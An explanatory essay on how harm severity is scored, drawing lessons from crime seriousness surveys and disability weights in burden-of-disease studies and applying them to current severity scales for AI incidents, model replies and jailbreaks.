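# Rating the severity of AI harms: lessons from crime seriousness and disease burden scaling

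## Why harms are given severity weights, and what kinds of number a rating can yield

A severity score is a number that expresses how bad one harm is relative to others, apart from how likely or frequent it is. Criminologists have built such scores since the 1960s by asking people to judge short descriptions of crimes, and health economists have done much the same with illnesses since the 1970s. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) can now use severity scores to compare the harmful outputs (texts, images or actions) of AI systems. A plain count of harmful outputs treats a rude reply the same as a workable recipe for a poison, and the older fields began with the same problem of counts that treat every case alike.

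### The crime index that counted everything once

From 1960 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) published a Crime Index, the sum of all police reports of seven offence types: murder, forcible rape, robbery, aggravated assault, burglary, larceny (ordinary theft) and motor vehicle theft. Each report added one to the total. *The National Survey of Crime Severity* (1985), a US Bureau of Justice Statistics report by the criminologist Marvin Wolfgang and three colleagues, points out that a hundred extra pocket pickings therefore raise the crime rate as much as a hundred extra murders. Because thefts far outnumber killings, a slight fall in property crime can also hide a large rise in violence.

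The FBI eventually agreed, and in June 2004 its advisory board approved dropping the index. The FBI's *Summary of the Uniform Crime Reporting (UCR) Program* explains that larceny made up 59.4 per cent of reported crime, so a place with many thefts and few murders looked worse than it was. The bureau has since reported separate totals for violent crime and property crime, which avoids the worst confusion but still counts a murder and an aggravated assault as one each.

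Forty years earlier, Wolfgang and Thorsten Sellin had proposed a weighted index in their book *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964). They objected to equal weights and also to using the legal names of crimes as units of measurement, since judges punish offences with the same name very differently. *Towards the Measurement of Criminality in Canada* (Akman, Normandeau and colleagues, 1968), which repeated the study there, gives examples. A boy who frightens a schoolmate into handing over his lunch money and an adult who uses force to take a wallet containing $500 are both counted as robbers. An offender who kills a motorist, rapes the man's wife and steals their money is counted as one murder, because the police record only the most serious part of the event.

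Sellin and Wolfgang wanted socially significant groups to judge the components of criminal events on a single dimension of delinquency, its gravity. They asked university students, juvenile court judges and Philadelphia police officers. The judgments would yield weights, and the index would be the weighted sum of events. Police descriptions of the injury, theft or damage would replace the legal label.

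An example from Akman and colleagues shows what severity weights add to a count of crimes. In one city, thefts of under $50 rise from 100 to 1,000 between two years, while thefts of over $50 fall from 500 to 100. The count nearly doubles, from 600 to 1,100, but the 900 additional small thefts outweigh the 400 fewer large ones only if a large theft is less than 2.25 times as bad as a small one. In the 1977 national survey behind the Bureau of Justice Statistics report, stealing $10 worth of property from outside a building scored 1.7, stealing $100 worth scored 3.6 and stealing $1,000 worth scored 6.9. Taking $10 as the typical small theft, crime became more serious if the large thefts were typically of $100 (a ratio of 2.1) and less serious if they were typically of $1,000 (a ratio of 4.1).

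Weighting a crime index does not always make it more informative, however. Epperlein and Nienstedt (1989), in *Reexamining the Use of Seriousness Weights in an Index of Crime*, recall Alfred Blumstein's 1974 finding that a weighted version of the national FBI index contributed no further information. This can happen when the mix of offences stays steady, because the weighted total is then the count multiplied by a constant, and the two rise and fall together. Weights are useful where the mix differs, for instance between two cities, which is the comparison in which the FBI found its own index misleading.

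### Comparing diseases that kill with diseases that disable

Health officials were used to death statistics, which leave out suffering that does not kill. According to Our World in Data (2026), drowning and measles cause early death but little disability, while cataract causes blindness and no deaths. A ministry choosing between lifeguards and eye surgery needs one unit that measures both early death and disability.

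In 1992, the World Bank commissioned what became the first Global Burden of Disease study. Chris Murray of Harvard and Alan Lopez of the World Health Organization (WHO) led the work, which covered more than 100 diseases and injuries. Mathers (2020), in *History of global burden of disease assessment at the World Health Organization*, recounts that many policy makers were surprised to see mental disorders among the leading causes of burden, alongside childhood diseases and road accidents.

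The study's unit was the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost, whether through early death or through illness. *The Global Burden of Disease concept*, a WHO guide, sets out the calculation:

- DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability
- Years of life lost = number of deaths × life expectancy remaining at the age of death
- Years lived with disability = number of new cases × disability weight × average duration in years

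The disability weight is the severity score in this formula. It runs from 0 (no health loss) to 1 (equivalent to death). A later variant multiplies the weight by the number of people who currently have the condition, so the formula no longer includes duration. *Quantifying burden of disease to support public health policy in Belgium* traces this variant to the 2010 round of the study.

Suppose that in one year two people in a district drown, each with 40 years of life expectancy left, and ten people go blind, each for the remaining 20 years of their lives. The drownings account for 2 × 40 = 80 DALYs. The guide's weight for blindness is 0.43, so the blindness accounts for 10 × 0.43 × 20 = 86 DALYs, slightly more than the drownings. But researchers revised the weights for the 2010 study by questioning a wider public in a new way, and the blogger jefftk (2014) lists the results in *Disability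 Weights*. The new weight for blindness is 0.195, which reduces the total for the same ten cases to 39 DALYs, less than half that of the drownings. The deaths, cases and years are the same in both calculations, so the change in weight alone reverses which problem looks bigger.

*The Global Burden of Disease concept* explains that a weight of 0.57 for paraplegia records how people on average trade one state of health against another. It does not mean that a paraplegic person is half dead or worth less than anyone else. Over a three-year period, living with paraplegia for all three years and then dying amounts to 3 × 0.57 = 1.7 lost years, while living in good health for one year and then dying amounts to 2 lost years. The weight therefore implies that people would prefer the longer life with paraplegia.

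Murray and Lopez built two further value choices, both unrelated to severity, into the 1990s study. They counted a year of young adulthood for more than a year of infancy or old age, and they discounted future years at 3 per cent annually. Discounting reduces L years to (1 − e^(−0.03L)) / 0.03, so 40 years become about 23 and 20 years become about 15. In the district above, the drownings then come to 47 DALYs and the blindness, at the older weight, to 65. Discounting has turned a near tie into a clear lead for blindness, although the severity weight for blindness is unchanged. Anyone who publishes a composite figure of harm should keep such choices visible and separate from the severity weights.

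The DALY has nonetheless become the standard measure in global health. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), the latest round of estimates, put the world's total at 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023. It also reported that the age-standardised burden of anxiety disorders had risen 62.8 per cent since 2010, an increase that would barely show in a table of deaths.

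### Three kinds of scale

Both fields multiply and add severity scores, which assumes that the scores are the kind of number that can meaningfully be multiplied and added. Three harms from the 1977 crime survey can illustrate the differences between kinds of number: picking a pocket of $10, a stabbing that puts the victim in hospital, and a stabbing that kills the victim.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. A pickpocketing, a stabbing that puts the victim in hospital and a killing might be labelled 1, 2 and 3, but 1, 2 and 10 would express the same order, and so would 1, 9 and 10. Comparing averages is therefore unreliable, because the result can depend on the labels. With 1, 2 and 3, a pickpocketing and a killing average 2, the same as two such stabbings. With 1, 2 and 10, the pair that includes the killing is worse, by 5.5 to 2, and with 1, 9 and 10 it is milder,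 by 5.5 to 9. An ordinal scale also doesn't show how far apart the harms are. jefftk points out that people in two countries could rank every illness identically, even if those in one thought the worst illness was a tenth as bad as death and those in the other thought it was nine tenths as bad.

On an interval scale, the differences between scores are also meaningful, but the zero point is arbitrary, as it is for temperature in degrees Celsius. If the survey scores for the three harms (3.3, 18.0 and 35.7) are interval numbers, adding 100 to each changes nothing of substance. The shift does not affect which average is higher, since the mixed pair averages 19.5 against 18.0 before it and 119.5 against 118.0 after it. But it does change ratios, and the killing goes from scoring 10.8 times as much as the pickpocketing to 1.3 times as much. It can also change which total is higher when the groups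 differ in size. One killing outweighs ten pickpocketings by 35.7 to 33.0 before the shift, but the ten pickpocketings outweigh the killing by 1,033 to 135.7 after it.

A ratio scale has a true zero, which here means no harm at all, and only the size of its unit is arbitrary. Multiplying all three scores by ten leaves the killing 10.8 times as bad as the pickpocketing, so it still outweighs ten pickpocketings.

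| Scale | What carries meaning | What a user may compute | What a user may not compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Medians; the number of cases at or above a level | Averages, totals, ratios |
| Interval | Order and differences | Averages; totals for groups of equal size | Ratios of scores; totals for groups of unequal size |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | All of these, and totals for any group if harms add up | Totals, if harms do not add up |

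The Bureau of Justice Statistics report criticizes category scales, on which raters choose a level such as 1 to 7, for having no zero point and no reliable distances between items. This is why Sellin and Wolfgang wanted ratio numbers and asked raters for them directly. Akman and colleagues list as one premise of the index that a ratio scale is suitable because its scores are supposed to be additive, meaning that the severity of several harms together equals the sum of their separate scores. A true zero does not guarantee this. Eleven pickpocketings at 3.3 each add up to 36.3, which is more than the score for one fatal stabbing. Few people would agree that the pickpocketings are worse, even though the public supplied each score.

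The two fields also differ in what their units mean. The crime survey expresses every score as a multiple of the theft of one dollar. Disability weights have an anchor, a fixed point that gives the scale an outside meaning. The anchor is death, which has a weight of 1, so a reader can get some sense of what 0.43 means without seeing the rest of the list.

### What severity leaves out

Severity is how bad a harm is if it occurs, and probability is how likely it is to occur. Frequency is how many times it occurs in a given period, which changes the total harm but not the severity score of a single case. Blame depends on what the person responsible intended or should have foreseen, so a person may deserve a great deal of blame or none for the same injury.

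To keep intent separate from outcome, Sellin and Wolfgang left attempted crimes that did no damage out of their index. They wanted to record the harm that a community had suffered. The British criminologist Leslie Wilkins, whom Akman and colleagues quote in support, imagined two areas with equal numbers of criminals and offences and the same intentions, but with less competent criminals in one. That area suffers less harm, and a figure that combined intent with outcome would hide the difference.

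Raters do not separate actual harm from intended harm unless prompted. In the 1977 survey, trying to kill someone with a gun that misfires, leaving the victim unharmed, scored 16.4, while stabbing a victim who needs no medical treatment scored 11.8. Respondents presumably rated the failed shooting higher because of what the gunman meant to do and nearly did.

### What a score for model outputs would be for

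The simplest use of severity ratings is deciding which incidents to deal with first. A response team needs only an ordinal scale to pick the worst case in a queue, but it needs a ratio scale to choose between one grave incident and forty slight ones.

Refusal thresholds place a further requirement on the scale, which is that a score of zero must mean no harm. A developer who wants a model to decline requests above a certain level of expected harm has to multiply severity by probability. Suppose one request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a harm scored 5,000, and another has a 1 in 10 chance of leading to a harm scored 20. The expected harms are 5 and 2, so the first request should be treated more strictly. Adding 100 to both scores moves the zero point and changes the expected harms to 5.1 and 12, which reverses the decision.

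Ranking models by the number of harmful outputs per thousand prompts repeats the crime index's mistake of counting minor and serious cases equally. A model that is often rude will look worse than one whose errors are rare but dangerous. Comparing average severity over the same set of prompts corrects this if the scores form at least an interval scale that includes harmless replies. Comparing the total harm from two models with different numbers of users requires a ratio scale and harms that can be added together. If the evaluator has only ordered labels from 1 to 5, the defensible choice is to report the number of outputs at each level.

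## How the severity of AI outputs and incidents is scored now

Nearly all the severity scales now used for AI are short lists of ordered levels, each with a written description. Different scales cover past incidents, possible future harms, single replies from a model, and techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. People with AI expertise wrote most of the descriptions, and language models now do much of the rating.

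### Past incidents and future risks

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI systems. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses a language model to score these reports. Its overview page, *How is AI harming us?*, puts the number of incidents at 1,600. The group's *AI Incident Tracker* page describes the scale, which has 13 categories of harm with five levels each, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

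Ten of the categories come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They cover injury and death, financial loss, and damage to infrastructure, property or the environment, as well as toxic content, unequal treatment, and violations of civil rights, democratic norms or privacy. The MIT group added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or can find out) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The scale applies to one incident at a time, so it misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses from automation.

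Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes how the tool rated incidents when he first applied it to the database. One call to the language model summarised the reports and listed the harms. A second call scored each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had misled the model. In spot checks, the model's rating differed from a human's by one or two levels for about a fifth of incidents. Policymakers can use the scores to sort many reports and look for trends. The 2026 World Disasters Report drew on the scores, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

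In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) adapted the ten-category version for forecasting. They recruited 272 experts for a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and may revise their own. The study covered 24 risks, such as fraud or environmental harm, and each expert rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among the five levels according to how likely they thought each level of harm was within five years. If a risk could cause several types of harm, they were supposed to use the highest level, according to the instructions that MIT FutureTech reproduces.

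The researchers averaged the answers to give each risk a severity score between 1 and 5 and a probability of catastrophe. Dangerous AI capabilities, for example, scored 3.49 and had a 21.5 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments took no further precautions. What the study calls severity is a forecast of how much harm a risk will do, so it also reflects how likely the harm is.

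### Single replies from a model

OpenAI scores the severity of individual replies. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) compared models trained to refuse dangerous requests with models trained to help as far as safety allows. To learn how bad the remaining failures were, as well as how many there were, they had a language model grade replies from 0 to 3 (negligible, low, moderate or high). They prompted the grader to identify the main category of harm, consider its likelihood and then its severity, and output a single digit.

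That digit combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a user may need the two separately. By the paper's rough descriptions, a reply rates as negligible if harm is extremely unlikely, and as high if the worst case is very severe. A reply with a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to an epidemic fits both. If a developer later learns that a harm is ten times less likely than the estimate behind the score, the developer cannot correct the score, because the grader outputs neither the probability nor the severity.

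Yuan and colleagues mostly report the share of replies at each level, which suits ordered labels. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7 per cent of the unsafe replies from o3, an older model trained to refuse, were of moderate or high harmfulness. For GPT-5 Thinking, trained by the new method, the share was 14.7 per cent. Human reviewers also rated replies to a different set of prompts, on a reversed scale from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe). The average ratings were 2.46 for o3 and 2.59 for GPT-5 Thinking, but these averages are meaningful only if the steps between the labels are equal. The share of clearly unsafe replies also halved, and that comparison is valid even if the steps are unequal.

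Severity also affects training. The reward for a reply is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both between 0 and 1, and the safety score falls as violations become more severe. A reply with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0.5 earns 0.45, the same as a perfectly safe reply that is half as helpful. The model therefore learns a specific trade-off between helpfulness and harm, which depends on the values of the intermediate safety scores.

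Other training methods score a reply on many criteria and add up the weighted scores. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, note that developers usually set the weights by hand. Their paper instead estimates the weights of 89 criteria from rankings of candidate replies, which is closer to what criminologists and health economists do. But the rankings came from the language models the researchers were about to train, so the weights do not record any human judgment of how bad the harms are.

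### Six levels of deaths and dollars

Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks a possible accident into steps and estimates how likely and how damaging each path is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for AI systems. Assessors assign each scenario one of six severity levels, from "marginal but non-trivial" to "globally catastrophic", and separately one of nine likelihood levels.

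A lookup table turns the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. A scenario that kills at least one person and has a chance of at least 1 in 10 receives a 4, as does one that kills at least 3.5 million people and has a chance of about 1 in 100 million. Both inputs stay on record, unlike with OpenAI's single digit, so a critic can dispute either one.

The death thresholds come from a formula. The authors multiply successive Fibonacci numbers (a sequence in which each number is the sum of the two before it), starting with 21. This gives 21, then 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on, which they round to 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million. They chose the starting point to produce practical thresholds, and then translated deaths into other kinds of harm. Dividing the dollar thresholds by the death thresholds shows the rate of exchange:

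| Level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 2 | 20 | $200 million | $10 million |
| 3 | 700 | $7 billion | $10 million |
| 4 | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million |
| 5 | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $10 million |
| 6 | 500 million | $400 trillion | $0.8 million |

The rate is $10 million per death at every level except 4 and 6. The figure at level 4 may be a mistake, since that rate would give $400 billion. At level 6 it would give $5,000 trillion, far more than all the wealth in the world. The table also equates one death with 300 people losing their jobs for a year or more. Readers may well disagree with that ratio, but they can see it in the table.

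### Jailbreaks and reportable incidents

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic found no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is and proposed one for cybersecurity in 2026. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 (IT Brief New Zealand). The scale measures capability gain, breadth of capability gain, ease of weaponization, and discoverability, and the partners in the work include Amazon, Microsoft and Google (Quartz, 2026).

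The first two of these concern how much more an attacker could do with the model. The other two mainly affect how likely an attack is, since a jailbreak that is hard to find or use will lead to fewer attacks. The final level combines potential harm with likelihood, much as OpenAI's grader does, but here the components are named and a reader can ask for each one. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposed a similar scheme. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, compares it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use to rank software vulnerabilities.

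Governments and standard-setters have used fewer levels. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) divides actual harm into incidents, serious incidents and disasters, and potential harm into hazards and serious hazards. According to TIME, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report only the most serious or safety-critical incidents to the authorities, which takes just one severity threshold.

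An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have federal agencies define common hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires. It bases this approach on the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. If the levels serve only to trigger duties, they have to be in the right order, but the distances between them do not matter.

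### Why a data breach and a death share a level

The distances do matter, and so does the alignment of the categories, once someone compares different kinds of harm. Three of the ten columns in the Delphi study's table show the difficulty:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
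| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data of over 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across society |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

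Level 2 excludes deaths, so level 3 starts at one death. At the bottom of level 3, one death corresponds to a privacy breach affecting just over 1,000 people. At the top, 99 deaths correspond to a breach affecting a million, or about 10,000 people per death. The implied number of people affected by a breach that equals one death therefore rises tenfold within the level.

The dollar value that the Delphi study's scale implies for a death also varies. It is $1 million throughout level 3, falls to $10,000 at the top of level 4, and is $100,000 at the start of level 5. Wisakanto and colleagues mostly use $10 million per death. As a result, a $5 million loss reaches level 3 of the Delphi study's five levels but is too small for the lowest of the six levels that Wisakanto and colleagues use.

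Nobody appears to have been asked whether these harms are equally bad. CSET supplied the categories, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative says it added the quantifiable criteria. Mylius offers the scale only as a relative measure within each category, and explicitly does not claim that a level means the same in different categories.

Saeri and colleagues needed more than that, because they ranked risks whose harms fall in different columns. They tested the table on six experts, who thought aloud as they used it, and then adjusted some thresholds. For example, they raised the threshold for catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. The change left a loss of $50 billion without a level. The new threshold made the scale more practical, but they did not set it by comparing financial loss with deaths or breaches.

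The researchers ask how many deaths would equal "systematic voter suppression", and concede that permanent authoritarian rule, which they placed beside one million deaths, might belong closer to 100 million. They suggest a separate Delphi study to settle the scale. Until such a study is done, the equivalence is the researchers' own choice.

The choice affects results even where the people who made it disclaim it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative offers a ready-made search that sorts incidents by their highest score in any category. With thresholds like those above, a data breach affecting two million people would appear above an accident that killed 50 people.

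### What equal steps assume

The Delphi study's mean severity also treats adjacent levels as equally far apart. Moving one percentage point of probability from negligible to minor raises the mean by 0.01, and so does moving one point from severe to catastrophic. In the physical harm column, the first move replaces minor injuries with worse ones, while the second can replace a hundred deaths with more than a million.

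Suppose one risk is certain to cause harm at level 3, and another has equal chances of causing harm at level 1 and level 5. Both have a mean level of 3, but the first would kill at most 99 people, while the second would kill more than 500,000 on average.

The published results contain a milder case. False information has a mean severity of 3.44, close to the 3.49 for dangerous capabilities, but its chance of catastrophe is 12.8 per cent against 21.5 per cent. If a catastrophe means a million deaths, that gap alone amounts to 87,000 expected deaths. The means are close only because false information has more probability at the middle levels and each step between levels counts as one point.

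Respondents to the 1977 crime survey rated a theft of $1,000 about four times as serious as one of $10. The financial levels are also spaced roughly a hundredfold apart. If the survey pattern held for much larger sums, losses of $10,000, $1 million and $100 million would have severities in the ratio 1 to 4 to 16. The levels that start at those sums are labelled 2, 3 and 4. These equal steps would be reasonable if severity instead rose by a fixed amount each time a loss grew a hundredfold.

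The MIT scale's lack of a zero also distorts totals. It rates incidents with no reported harm of the type in question as negligible, which scores 1, so five of them add up to the same total as one catastrophe. OpenAI's scale avoids this by starting at 0, but adding its scores would still make three replies of low harmfulness as bad as one of high harmfulness.

### The case for coarse levels

Coarse levels are still a reasonable choice for some purposes. They are quick to apply and easy to explain, and they need no survey. A language model can score 1,600 incidents in each of 13 categories and rescore them whenever the definitions change. A team that finds a threshold in the wrong place can move it the same day, as Saeri and colleagues did after their pilot.

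Levels also work when information is poor. Incident reports vary in detail, and a rater who cannot tell whether a fraud cost $3 million or $30 million can still place it at level 3. Wisakanto and colleagues make a similar argument about unprecedented events, where an exact figure would suggest a precision that nobody has. Others can also check thresholds in deaths or dollars against the facts. Mylius found that the model's ratings differed from a human's less often in categories with such thresholds than in those that depend on wording, such as discrimination.

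Few would dispute the order of the levels within one category, since 50 deaths are clearly worse than five. That order is enough to identify the worst incidents of one kind, or to count how many reached each level this year and last. But it can't show whether a year with more data breaches and fewer deaths was better or worse. That comparison requires deciding how many breaches are as bad as one death, and current scales imply an answer only through where their designers happened to set the thresholds between levels.

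## Deciding what the score measures and describing the cases

Before asking people to compare a data breach with a death, an evaluator has to decide what "worse" means and then write a description of each case. In the burden of disease studies, rewording one description multiplied the weight for deafness by more than six.

### Harm or wrongfulness

In 1966, two years after Sellin and Wolfgang proposed their damage-based index, the criminologist G. N. G. Rose objected that nobody can judge an event apart from the people in it. On this view, a grown man's punch and a frightened child's punch are different events, even if both break a nose. Supporters of the index replied that an offender's traits affect how much blame he deserves but do not change the damage.

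The reply is sound for offenders but weaker for victims, since a punch that bruises a young man may put an old man in hospital. It also concerns what raters should do, and only an experiment can show whether they do it. Marc Riedel's *Perceived Circumstances, Inferences of Intent and Judgments of Offense Seriousness* (Journal of Criminal Law and Criminology, 1975) examines whether raters infer intent and let it affect their judgment.

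The 1977 US survey, in which people scored crimes by comparison with a bicycle theft, suggests that intent and identity matter a good deal. Each of these cases from the Bureau of Justice Statistics report ends in exactly one death:

| Case | Score |
|---|---|
| A parent beats a young child to death | 47.8 |
| A man stabs his wife to death | 39.2 |
| A person stabs a victim to death | 35.7 |
| A woman stabs her husband to death | 27.9 |
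| A factory knowingly pollutes a city's water and one person dies | 19.9 |
| A reckless driver kills someone | 19.5 |
| A shop owner knowingly sells bad cooking oil and the buyer dies | 17.8 |

The first case scores 2.7 times as much as the last. Part of that gap may reflect harm, since a child loses more years of life than most adults, and a violent death is presumably more terrifying than a poisoning. But harm can hardly explain why a man who kills his wife scores 39.2 and a woman who kills her husband scores 27.9, when the weapon, the relationship and the outcome are the same. Many respondents may have imagined the wife defending herself against a violent man. That would be a reason to blame her less, but it wouldn't reduce the harm to the husband.

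Scores for beatings are harder to interpret. Among assaults with fists that put the victim in hospital, a teenage boy beating his father scored 7.9, a man beating a stranger 11.8, a teenage boy beating his mother 15.9 and a man beating his wife 18.3. Raters may have pictured worse injuries for the women or thought the attacks on them more shameful. The victim's relationship to the attacker also does not always move the score in the same direction. Mark Warr's *Public Perceptions and Reactions to Violent Offending and Victimization* describes a study of Seattle residents in which being beaten up by a stranger scored 7.63 out of 10 for seriousness and being beaten up by "someone you know" scored 6.17. Raters may have taken that phrase to suggest a quarrel between friends more than violence at home.

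Moral norms also affect the scores. Two people willingly engaging in a homosexual act, which was still a crime in some states, scored 1.3. This was higher than the scores for disturbing a neighbourhood with loud noise (1.1) and trespassing in the backyard of a private home (0.6), although both of those acts affect other people. An analyst who treated the scores as amounts of damage would count the consensual act as more damaging than two trespasses.

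The interviewers asked about seriousness, not harm, so the respondents were not making a mistake. Warr's review treats seriousness as a matter of perception, since crimes share no natural unit and people may disagree about how much weight to give an injury or a loss. The respondents' answers become misleading when someone reads them as a measure of damage.

Warr (1989), in *What Is the Perceived Seriousness of Crimes?*, tried to separate judgments of how wrong a crime is from judgments of how much it harms its victims. He mailed questionnaires to 665 people in Dallas and received 336 usable replies, mostly from white residents. He found that wrongfulness and harm form two distinct dimensions, and that personal, property and public order crimes differ systematically on them. People's ratings of a crime's seriousness followed whichever of the two they judged greater. A substantial minority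 saw no moral differences between the crimes and judged them by harm alone.

If the seriousness score for prostitution mostly reflects disapproval and the score for burglary mostly reflects loss, dividing one by the other does not compare two amounts of the same thing. The average score also combines ratings from people who apply different rules, so it can change with the make-up of the sample even if nobody changes their opinion.

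Later researchers kept the two dimensions. Rosenmerkel's *Wrongfulness and Harmfulness as Components of Seriousness of White-Collar Offenses* (2001) applied them to white-collar crime, and Akdeniz's *What Makes a Crime Serious?* (2020) tested Warr's model again. *Measuring the public's perceptions of crime seriousness* (2025), a review in the *Journal of Criminology*, argues that public assessments often fail to combine harmfulness and wrongfulness systematically with intent, and develops a new scale. There is a case for treating intent separately, because the reckless driver in the table did something wrong without intending a death, while the couple in the survey intended an act that many people would not call wrong.

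Leaving intent out of the descriptions only partly solves the problem, because ordinary verbs imply it. In *Exploring the Dimensions of Judged Offense Seriousness*, Gottfredson (1981) kept aggravating and mitigating circumstances out of his 162 short crime descriptions as far as possible, but some remained. The 1,024 students whose answers he used gave "a person plans to kill someone for a fee" a score of 2.42, on a scale where the gravest case scored 2.59. Killing someone in a barroom free-for-all scored only 1.68, although only that description mentions a death.

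The lesson for rating model outputs is to ask explicitly about harm and collect any judgment of wrongfulness separately. Suppose one reply contains a racial slur and another gives a plausible but wrong dose for a common medicine. If raters are asked only how bad each reply is, they may judge the slur by how much it offends their values and the dose by how it could harm a patient, and a single set of scores would not show that they had used different criteria.

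### Loss of health or loss of welfare

Health economists had to decide what kind of loss a disability weight should measure, though they did not have to worry much about blame. An illness can make people less healthy and can also make their lives worse, and the two losses may differ in size. In the weights for the 2013 burden study, for example, infertility in someone who has never had a child has a weight of 0.008, slightly less than the 0.010 for tooth decay with symptoms. That ranking is defensible if the weights measure only health, since an infertile person may feel perfectly well, but it is hard to believe that people would rather be rid of the tooth decay.

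*Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) explains that the weights in the 2010 study were meant to measure loss of health, not the broader loss of welfare. The survey therefore described two imaginary people to each respondent in a sentence or so and asked which was healthier. Complete hearing loss received a weight of 0.033, and severe neck pain received 0.286, almost nine times as much.

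The word "healthier" probably contributed to this. Someone in constant pain sounds ill, but many people would call a deaf person healthy if they were otherwise fit. The description also left out the difficulty that a deaf person may have in communicating and relating to others, so a respondent who had never known anyone deaf might not have thought of it.

Critics held that such a low weight understates what deafness takes from people. This matters in practice because governments use burden estimates to decide where money should go, and spending on a condition with a small weight looks like a poor use of it. The designers held that the DALY measures health, and that asking about general welfare would measure something else. Measuring only health has an advantage, since a welfare weight from one country might not suit another. How much deafness reduces a person's welfare depends on schools,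 interpreters, the job market and the attitudes of neighbours. But a reader who takes the DALY for a measure of everything that matters will be misled.

On the descriptions, Salomon and colleagues largely accepted the criticism. Commentators had pointed to wording that could favour one condition over another, and the team agreed that short descriptions inevitably omit something. Separate groups of experts had also drafted the descriptions for different groups of conditions, which left some unevenness in language and detail. For the 2013 revision the team rewrote 30 of them. They surveyed 30,660 people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden and pooled the answers with those of the 30,230 people from the earlier surveys. Some of the weights changed a great deal:

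| Condition | What the new description added | 2010 weight | 2013 weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete hearing loss | Difficulty communicating and relating to others | 0.033 | 0.215 |
| Treated spinal cord injury below the neck | Incontinence | 0.047 | 0.296 |
| Treated spinal cord injury at the neck | Incontinence | 0.369 | 0.589 |

A thousand completely deaf people now account for 215 DALYs a year, up from 33. Their disability weight is also much closer to the weight for the most severe level of neck pain, which is 0.304 in the 2013 list.

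New respondents alone could not easily have produced these jumps. For the 185 conditions whose descriptions stayed the same, the old and new weights correlated at 0.992, and the largest change was 0.13. After larger edits, the weight for complete hearing loss rose by 0.18 and that for treated spinal injury below the neck by 0.25. Smaller edits, such as those to the descriptions of mild depression and intellectual disability, produced small shifts.

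The revision also helps settle why the first weight for deafness was so low. The European respondents still had to say who was healthier, yet the weight rose more than sixfold, so the wording of the case must have mattered more than the word "healthier". A question about welfare might have raised the weight further. The new description already includes part of what such a question would measure, because trouble relating to other people harms someone's social life as well as threatening their mental health. A researcher who has chosen a narrow definition of harm can therefore widen it while writing the cases, perhaps without noticing.

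Scorers of model outputs have to make the same decision about how broadly to define the loss. If a chatbot's bad advice ends a user's friendship, a scale for psychological harm will capture only any distress the user feels, while a scale for welfare will also capture the loss of the friendship itself. Either scale can be right. Problems arise when the description of one output mentions loneliness and lost sleep while the description of another covers only the financial loss.

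### Labels, scenarios and missing details

The simplest case description is a label, such as "robbery" or "privacy violation". Most records already include labels, but, as Sellin and Wolfgang found with the legal names of crimes, one label can cover very different events. In the 1977 survey, a robbery in which the offender used force to take $10 but did no physical harm scored 5.1, while one in which the offender shot a struggling victim dead scored 43.2. Two raters may therefore give "robbery" very different scores only because they are imagining different robberies.

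Short scenarios reduce this problem, and Gottfredson's procedure is a good model for writing them. He wanted to include minor offences, which earlier lists had neglected, so he collected arresting officers' reports from a probation department in New York State, choosing two at random for every type of misdemeanour in its records. He divided each report into separate acts and summarised each act in one or two sentences. Together with items from earlier surveys, these summaries made about 2,500 statements, which he reduced to 162 by removing repetitions. The descriptions were therefore based on what offenders had done rather than on what a researcher could think of.

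A scenario still has to state what happened as a result. The 1977 survey described some offences several times with different outcomes, and once with none:

| Offence | No outcome stated | Mild outcome | One death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory knowingly pollutes a city's water | 13.0 | 6.9 (one person ill, no treatment needed) | 19.9 |
| Shop owner knowingly sells bad cooking oil | 7.7 | 8.2 (buyer sees a doctor) | 17.8 |

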